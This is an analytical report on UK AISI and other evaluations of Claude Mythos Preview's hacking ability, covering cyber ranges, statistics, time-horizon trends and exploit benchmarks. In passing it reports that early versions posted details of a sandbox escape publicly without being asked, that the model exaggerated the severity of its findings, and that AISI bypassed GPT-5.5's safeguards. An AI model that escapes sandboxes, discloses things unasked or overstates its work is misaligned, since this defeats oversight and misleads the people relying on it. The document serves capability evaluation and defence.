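In May AISI wrote only that it had since received a newer checkpoint. Epoch AI identified this as the version Anthropic gave to Glasswing partners on 7 April, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reported that partners had it. Although that headline calls the model new, about fifty organisations had already been able to use it for five weeks.

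The shared name continued to cause confusion. In a 22 May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both ranges, but didn't give the success rates or specify the checkpoint. Anyone who compared the update with the April report would have read that the same model had both failed and completed Cooling Tower.

AISI did not explain what had changed between the two versions of the model. A small gain in reliability at each step could have doubled the number of complete takeovers, because errors compound over 32 steps. If the model gets one try at each step and all steps are equally hard, finishing 30% of the time requires getting each step right about 96.3% of the time, and finishing 60% of the time requires about 98.4%.

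### What an early test can miss

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the size of the model's advance was "bounded by" its failure to complete a range simulating industrial equipment, evidently Cooling Tower. It was the early snapshot that had failed. AISI found that the version going to partners on the day the card was published could complete the range, so the reassurance was already out of date.

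The card warned that the outside results were a lower bound, but the reason it gave was that the model was still improving when it reached the token limit. The unfinished training was a second reason, which readers could easily miss because nearly all the other results in the card came from the final snapshot.

The early snapshot had also failed to find any new way to break out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. AISI's May post did not revisit that test, so the failure is evidence only about the early snapshot, and the partners' version might succeed.

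METR, another outside group, also tested an early version during a limited period in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's published estimate of how long a task the model can handle therefore does not describe the partners' version either.

An early version of a model can be more worrying than the finished one. All the severe incidents of reckless behaviour in Anthropic's system card, such as posting details of a sandbox escape on public websites unasked, involved earlier versions that had not yet had some of the most effective training against such behaviour. A tester who saw only those versions could have overestimated how often the final model would misbehave and underestimated how well it could hack. Later training can also make a model worse at particular tasks. When AISI compared successive models, the newer ones did worse than their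 predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An early score is therefore a reasonable guess at the finished model's minimum, but the finished model could still score lower.

Testing early still makes sense, because the developer has time to act on the findings. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots and bases its final judgement on the versions it might release, along with the trend during training. If they had the access, outside testers could similarly test an early checkpoint, repeat the most important tests on the version that users receive, and name the version in each report. AISI did repeat its range tests, but the public saw the results five weeks after partners had received the model. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates as much as a new release can.

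Developers decide whether a tester sees a model, and which version. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later in 2026 without giving it to AISI first, although AISI had been allowed to test its predecessor. Even a finished model can differ from the version the public uses. AISI tested two OpenAI models in December with their cyber safeguards switched off, and warned that the results did not reflect how the models would perform with the safeguards on.

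### How much can ten attempts show?

Doubling the number of successes from three to six looks decisive, but each attempt either succeeds or fails, and ten such results leave a lot to chance. A confidence interval shows how much. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed one. If a model succeeds in a share *s* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval contains each rate *p* for which

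|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the true rate and the observed share of successes. A model with a true success rate of 60% would average six successes in ten attempts, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Three successes would be 30 points below that average, or just under two standard errors, so 60% is about the highest true rate that fits the April result.

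| Checkpoint and range | Full solves | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Early, Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Newer, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The 7% to 65% interval given earlier for the April result comes from a more cautious method. Under either method, the intervals for the early and newer checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap widely. For instance, a true success rate of 45% would fit both results.

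Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two rates differ, so a direct comparison is better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The two checkpoints together had nine successes in twenty attempts. If they were equally good, those successes would be scattered at random among the attempts. They would then split five and four about 63% of the time, and six and three or more unevenly the other 37%. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

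That is weak evidence of an improvement, but hardly evidence against one. The early checkpoint succeeded three times in ten, so the newer one would have needed nine successes in ten for the difference to be statistically significant. Eight would have fallen just short, with a p-value of 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint, which could cost around $200,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

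It is uncertain whether the newer checkpoint is better, and even less certain by how much. It succeeded twice as often in the test, but by a standard approximation the true ratio of success rates could be anywhere from about 0.7 to nearly 6.

### The evidence beyond the solve counts

AISI's May post also plots the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against the number of tokens used. This average rises when more attempts finish. If the four failures in May got about as far as the seven in April, roughly 18 steps each, the extra takeovers alone would have raised the average from 22 steps to about 26. Part of the higher curve therefore reflects the extra takeovers and is not separate evidence of improvement. Checking whether the failed attempts also got further would require the step counts of individual attempts, which the chart does not show. Its range from worst to best does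 not help, because both checkpoints completed all 32 steps in their best attempts.

The early checkpoint was still improving when it ran out of tokens, whereas the newer one had levelled off by the halfway point in the five runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. So the newer checkpoint seems to have been faster as well as more successful, and the early one might have closed some of the gap with a larger token budget. With so few runs, the evidence is only moderately strong.

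The Cooling Tower results are better evidence, mainly because they come from a separate test. Epoch AI lists every model except the newer checkpoint at none out of ten. Using that count, Fisher's test gives an unconvincing p-value of about 0.21 for the difference between the two checkpoints. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, and a version of the test that combines them gives about 0.07. Later training sometimes makes models worse, so 0.07 seems fairer than half that figure, which would be below 0.05 but would assume that only an improvement was plausible.

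The solves also partly answer the question about industrial systems left open in April. The newer checkpoint, which partners were using, completed both the office-style and industrial parts of this one range, Cooling Tower. It is still unknown whether the early checkpoint could have handled the industrial part.

Epoch AI compared the two versions using results from many hacking tests and judged the partners' version to be much stronger. Its comparison includes AISI's scores on The Last Ones, so it is not fully independent of them. The combined evidence makes it very likely that the newer checkpoint was better at hacking, but does not establish that it was twice as good.

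### Why repeated attempts matter to an attacker

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 30% | Chance of at least one success at 60% |
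|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 97% | over 99% |

Five attempts at a success rate of 30% therefore have about the same chance of producing at least one success as two attempts at 60%. Even with the early checkpoint, an attacker willing to pay for five attempts would probably succeed. But the success rates are uncertain. With the Wilson limits in place of the observed rates, the early checkpoint's chance of succeeding within five attempts could be anywhere from 43% to 99%, and the newer one's chance within two attempts could be from 53% to 97%.

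How much the improvement matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to break into one particular network and can keep trying mostly saves money and time. A criminal who makes one attempt on each of a hundred similar networks would expect to take over about 60 of them instead of 30.

The cost per takeover falls too. At the low estimate of $2,500 for a full attempt, a takeover would cost about $4,200 at a 60% success rate, half as much as at 30%. AISI distinguishes between spending tokens on one long attempt and spreading them over several shorter ones. Shorter attempts would have been a better use of the money here, because the newer checkpoint made almost no progress after 50 million tokens. If the pattern seen in five runs holds, stopping each attempt at that point would lower the cost per takeover to about $2,100.

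All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. That is reasonable for separate runs on the same simulated network, but a real network does not reset after a failure. A failed attempt might crash a machine, lock an account or alert the defenders, any of which would make the next attempt harder. And if a network lacks the weaknesses that the model can exploit, the fifth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. On the other hand, an attacker could start the second attempt with the passwords and network map from the first, which would make success more likely than the formula implies.

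## How fast is AI hacking ability growing?

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best AI models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than that trend predicted. AISI cannot tell how much better, because the two models solved almost all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite. Estimates for software tasks, a related skill, show similar or slightly faster growth.

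### From task times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR introduced the measure for software tasks in March 2025. AISI applies it to the self-contained puzzles in its narrow cyber suite.

AISI first gives each task a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the whole suite and works out how the success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which AISI would expect it to succeed on 80% of similar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

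Few tasks take exactly 16 minutes, so testers have to fit a curve through the results for tasks of all lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (L/H)ᵏ)

Here *L* is the length of the task, *H* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *H* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1. The predicted success rate is then 80% on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. In this example, the 80% horizon (15 minutes) is a quarter of the 50% horizon (60 minutes), so one tester's 80% figure is not comparable with another's 50% figure.

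A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. In METR's tests, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

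The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult.

### AISI's doubling times

To measure growth, AISI takes the models that were the most capable at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. On such a curve the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

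H = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months, whether measured at a 50% or an 80% success rate. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Horizons grow a little less than threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

AISI describes this as an acceleration, and it probably is one, but the size of the change may depend partly on the period chosen. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they improved quickly. The starting date also made a difference in a separate study of hacking tasks by the firm Lyptus Research. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*,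 Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024.

### Why nobody can pin down Mythos Preview's horizon

Mythos Preview was well ahead of the February trend, according to a rough calculation that is not AISI's own. Anthropic announced it a little over six months after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months, that horizon would have grown to about 40 minutes by the time of the announcement, and would not have reached eight hours until late August 2027. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the suite, each rated at eight hours or more, in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every run, and solved the sixth in every run once AISI removed its token limit.

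Six tasks are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview's horizon is at least eight hours. A model that always solves 80% of all possible tasks of this length and never solves the others would still solve all six tasks in a random sample about 26% of the time. Running the same six again would not reveal the weakness, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

The upper end is even less certain. To find a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough that it starts to fail, and AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A model that became unreliable at 15 hours could get the same scores as one that became unreliable at 150. AISI calculates its margins of error by drawing tasks and runs at random from its results a thousand times and recalculating the horizon each time. If the results contain almost no failures on long tasks, the random samples contain too few to estimate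 where the model becomes unreliable, so the upper margin of error is very wide.

The task lengths are also doubtful, since AISI has only a few human timings for these six tasks. An expert may be able to finish some of the tasks in less than their rated time.

METR had a larger set of long tasks, but the best models soon saturated that too. In January, METR (2026) revised its method and increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had human timings for only five of them. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the new set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

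Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single scale that does not depend on human completion times. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A model seven months ahead of AISI's trend would have a horizon of a little under two hours, well short of eight hours. The two scales need not match, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that the perfect score on six long tasks reflects a true horizon of many hours.

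The results on the simulated networks are a reason to doubt the lower figure. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a network that would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts. That is longer than any task in the narrow suite. However, the checkpoint had up to 40 times as many tokens as in the narrow suite, and AISI leaves the simulated networks out of its estimate because it had only two.

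### What the token limit does to the estimate

The limit of 2.5 million tokens per task shortens AISI's horizons. The method only works if models fail some tasks, though, and AISI reports that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

The token limit's effect on the measured growth rate is less clear. Newer models gain more from larger budgets than older ones do, so a fixed limit probably hides part of their progress. But newer models also tend to use fewer tokens on a given task, so some of the measured growth may come from greater efficiency rather than from solving problems that earlier models could not have solved with more tokens. An attacker benefits either way, but the doubling time does not measure skill alone.

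### How far to trust the doubling time

AISI fitted its trend to a small number of models, so one unusual model could have distorted it. To check, AISI left out each model in turn and recalculated the doubling time. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the fast growth before Mythos Preview.

That range understates the uncertainty, because the check changes the models but not the tasks. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing some faulty ones and correcting others. Its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (about 5.4 months to 4.3). The two sets of models overlapped heavily, and METR attributed most of the change in individual models' time horizons to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. A different selection of hacking puzzles could plausibly move AISI's figure by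 a similar amount.

Errors in the human completion times probably affect the doubling time much less than the horizons themselves. If AISI had rated every task at twice its true length, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would not change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this with METR's software tasks. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

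An error that grows with the length of the task does not cancel out in this way. If AISI has overestimated mainly how long its longest tasks take, for which it has the fewest timings, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did. ErnestScribbler identifies a related problem, which the available data could not settle. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower.

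A doubling can also represent different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon on AISI's suite falls within that 2-to-30-minute range. If hacking puzzles behave like METR's tasks, some of the growth up to 2025 took relatively little improvement in ability, while a jump from well under an hour to several hours would take much more.

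### The pace on software tasks

AISI used METR's data, the closest outside comparison, to calculate the doubling time of the 80% horizon on software tasks, starting with OpenAI's first reasoning model in late 2024. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. METR uses its own tasks and human timings, so the agreement makes it less likely that AISI's result comes from some oddity of its puzzles. The two estimates are not fully independent, though, because they cover many of the same models and METR's suite includes some hacking tasks.

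Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also reported that public models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
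| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI in May 2026 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Largely software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The difference between 4.2 and 3.6 months is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026, because the two figures use different success rates and tasks. METR's estimate had also changed by more than 0.6 months in January, when METR changed its task suite. The two figures are better evidence that progress on software did not slow down after Mythos Preview.

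Time horizons can grow at similar rates for different kinds of tasks and still differ widely in length, so a horizon means little without knowing which tasks it was measured on. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but only about three hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks, where it could use up to two million tokens. In a January note on the limits of the time-horizon method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models misread the screen.

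In May, AISI did not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Two companies beat the trend within weeks of each other, so a fluke in one company's training is a less likely explanation. But two models are not enough to establish a new rate, especially since AISI could not measure their horizons properly.

AISI does not seem to have published a newer doubling time. In July 2026 it measured the pace another way, by estimating how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the narrow suite as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seemed to be catching up.

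This lag gives defenders a rough idea of how long companies can restrict access to a new skill. It can't firmly predict when an open model will be as capable as Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with the models that came before the jump.

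## Was Mythos Preview ahead of other models, or overhyped?

In spring 2026 Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of other models at turning known flaws into working attacks, especially against a browser engine with its defences on. The evidence that it was far ahead at finding new flaws is much weaker, because discoveries rose at the same time as spending on the search. On AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview within weeks, but not the newer one that Anthropic's partners had.

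### The sceptical case

AISI published results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 17 days after its report on Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on expert-level puzzles 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time. GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, and both averaged about 22 steps. Both got stuck in the office-style part of Cooling Tower.

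Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, to the public within a few weeks. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded from AISI's results that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

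Other critics argued that much weaker models could do some of what Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small, cheap models the code containing two of the showcased flaws. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, though another came close. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which decides where to look and checks the results. He founded AISLE, a firm that sells such a system.

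The sceptics' best-known example is curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received the results of a Mythos Preview scan on 6 May and described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and the last to be an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counted the other four as false positives.) Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

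### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

The April comparison was with the early checkpoint. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had taken over The Last Ones six times in ten, and now gave GPT-5.5's figure as three in ten. The newer checkpoint had also completed Cooling Tower three times, while GPT-5.5 had never completed it. GPT-5.5's record was identical to the early checkpoint's, so the evidence from these two ranges that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5 is likewise suggestive but not conclusive.

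Many of the other tests were too easy to show a gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on AISI's practitioner puzzles, and both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Epoch AI found the same problem in public tests, where Mythos Preview had essentially reached the ceiling on Cybench and on CyberGym, in which models have to reproduce crashes from known flaws. Faulty tasks can put the real ceiling below 100%, so two models may both have reached it even if neither has a perfect score.

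Writing for Anthropic, Cheng and colleagues argued that no public exploit test in April was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. That claim served Anthropic's interests, but the model did lead on two harder tests released in May, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, published in June, combines about fifteen benchmarks. Few models have taken every test, so an index like this has to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty from all the scores together.

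Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so both models very probably beat the trend. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain, and the two intervals overlap between three and five months. The Mythos Preview figures are for the partners' checkpoint, and the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5.

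The index counts each of AISI's four puzzle tiers as a separate benchmark, scored by average success rate, although the two lower tiers are nearly saturated. It scores The Last Ones by the average share of its 32 steps that a model completed, so the early checkpoint's 22 steps count as 69%, and a complete takeover earns no extra credit.

Epoch AI left out the newer checkpoint's three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps. The index therefore omits a test that no other model had completed, and may slightly understate Mythos Preview's lead.

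Another choice probably favours Mythos Preview. One of the four tests behind most of its lead is SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test of stealing funds from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Epoch AI describes the test as having 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%. That score seems to come from Cheng and colleagues, who used an updated version with 12 contracts, which would make it much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 405.

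Most of the fifteen benchmarks test how well a model builds exploits, so the index provides little evidence of how well it finds undiscovered flaws.

### Exploiting known flaws

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collected 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model an input that triggered it and two hours to use it to run code without permission. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. The researchers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in this way at all, so some of the failures don't reflect a lack of skill.

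These results give several reasons to doubt Mythos Preview's lead. The researchers counted a success only if the model used the flaw it had been given. If successes using other flaws are included, the gap almost disappears, at 226 to 210. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, which the researchers regard as the hardest of the three targets. The test was also not quite even. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models had identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

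The gap widened when the researchers turned the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. On V8 alone, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 and GPT-5.5 on 3.

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) found an even larger gap. They tested models on 41 known flaws in V8 with every defence on, and gave each model the developers' fix, which reveals where the flaw was. They scored each attempt on 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Nearly all the models could reach the faulty code and cause crashes. Mythos Preview got as far as running any code on 18 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so on none in the main test, and on one with OpenAI's own scaffold.

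Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in this test, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts. In one attempt, the model built a reliable exploit for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI expert puzzles, April | 68.6% | 71.4% |
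| The Last Ones, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, defences off, any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 45 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, Linux kernel, defences off | 12 | 22 |
| ExploitBench, main test | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

The two studies agree more than you would expect from their headline figures. Mythos Preview was far ahead in both against V8 with its defences on. Its lead was smaller elsewhere, and it was behind on the Linux kernel. Its improvement over earlier Claude models is much harder to dispute, since Opus 4.6 managed a tenth as many exploits on ExploitGym and never got its own code to run on ExploitBench.

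AISI's tests belong on this side of the argument because AISI planted the weaknesses that a model had to find. Its results therefore don't fully support Schneier's title, which is about finding vulnerabilities.

### Finding new flaws

Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the model's arrival, but also with up to $100 million in free usage for Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

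Firefox is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. The browser's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of them found by Mythos Preview, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone hired by a system's owner to break into it). Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had already found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. But nobody has published how much computing each model's search used.

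A fair test would give several models the same code and the same budget. The closest Epoch AI could find was a private Anthropic test in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8, a later model with less specialised access, did so in 61.5%. That is a real lead, but much smaller than the one on ExploitBench.

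Firms that tested the model got mixed results. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, reported that it missed 42% fewer flaws in web applications than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. Ziegler's firm, XBOW, counts a flaw only when the model shows it can exploit it, so the test measures both finding and exploiting flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested only finding, on a type of flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos Preview came 15th of 17 by share of known flaws found. However, Semgrep ran it inside a product set up to look for many types of flaw at once, and marked its answers by a different method.

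AISLE's experiment is weaker than it appears. Fort gave the models only the relevant function, and the question about OpenBSD pointed them to the behaviour that caused the flaw. Recognising a flaw is also easier than knowing when there is none. When Fort later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, only one called it safe every time. A tool that keeps reporting flaws in repaired code would overwhelm developers with false alarms.

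In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep ran a harder test, giving five other models the whole file and simply asking them to find the vulnerability. None of them found either flaw, according to the penetration tester's essay. But Semgrep ran only eight tests per model, whereas Anthropic ran about a thousand across OpenBSD. Vidoc Security used a more favourable set-up in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, with an agent reviewing the code in sections. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none, The Decoder reported in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. So at least one older model could find the subtler flaw with the right scaffold, which supports Fort's main point better than Fort's own experiment does.

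The curl result is harder to interpret. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found. But many flaws remained. Later in May, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. At the end of June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed vulnerabilities. The Mythos Preview scan had found one. The comparison looks bad for the model, but it sets a single scan against weeks of work by many researchers.

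Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. Stenberg's experience only partly supports this. The scan described about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any mistakes, but three of the five vulnerabilities it reported were false alarms. Ziegler also found that the model tended to exaggerate how much its findings mattered in practice.

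### Where the two sides disagree

Fort accepts that Mythos Preview is very capable and that building exploits may depend more on having the best model, but argues that defenders mostly need to find, check and repair flaws, and can do that now with cheaper models. Ziegler's cost figures are consistent with this. For the same money, running another model for longer often gave better results than running Mythos Preview briefly.

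This is a good argument against waiting for access to Mythos Preview, but it does little to show that Anthropic was wrong to restrict the model. Anthropic's main worry was that attackers would use it to build exploits, and its lead is best established in that area. The stronger objection to the restriction is that GPT-5.5 was already public and roughly as good on the Linux kernel and on AISI's puzzles. OpenAI relied on safeguards instead of restricting access. Wang and colleagues found that these blocked every attempt to build an exploit with ordinary prompts, but in six hours AISI developed a bypass that worked on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and AISI could not confirm whether the final version held.

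## Would the results hold against a defended network?

AISI's April and May results probably overstate how well Claude Mythos Preview would do against a company whose staff watch for intruders. Nobody can say by how much, because AISI has not reported a test of the model against active defenders. In December 2026, AISI reported that two newer OpenAI models had taken over a simulated network with much stronger security, which AISI had spent five months building. But nobody responded to alarms on that network either, and AISI did not test Mythos Preview on it.

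### What the April and May ranges left out

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the network for signs of an attack. If the team spots an intruder, it can disconnect a machine, change stolen passwords or close the way in. Nobody did any of this on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, so a password the model stole early on would still work hours later.

AISI noted in April that the ranges also lacked defensive tools. One such tool is endpoint protection, software that runs on each computer and blocks programs it recognises as malicious. It often recognises well-known attack tools, which the model could use freely on The Last Ones. Against it, the model would have had to adapt its tools or find another route, using more tokens and adding another point where it could get stuck.

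AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, either. An AI agent works largely by trial and error, and on an undefended range an error only uses up tokens. On a monitored network, a burst of failed logins could end the attack. The persistence that helps recent models finish long tasks would then be a disadvantage.

Even a small risk of detection at each step adds up. Suppose each of the 32 steps on The Last Ones had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. An attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed about 52% of the time, so the newer checkpoint's success rate would fall from 60% to about 31%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to about 2%. These detection rates are illustrative, and real ones vary enormously.

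### How much difference defenders make

An exercise by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shows how much defences vary. CISA's own human attackers targeted a water company and a government body at the same time. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water company's staff quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, while the government body failed to act on its alerts. The water company's staff took affected machines off the network in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026). At the government body, thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones.

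The attackers still took over both networks eventually. A fast response can stop one attempt without stopping a determined attacker. The government body had alarms but effectively no defenders, so AISI's undefended ranges may resemble some real organisations more than they appear to.

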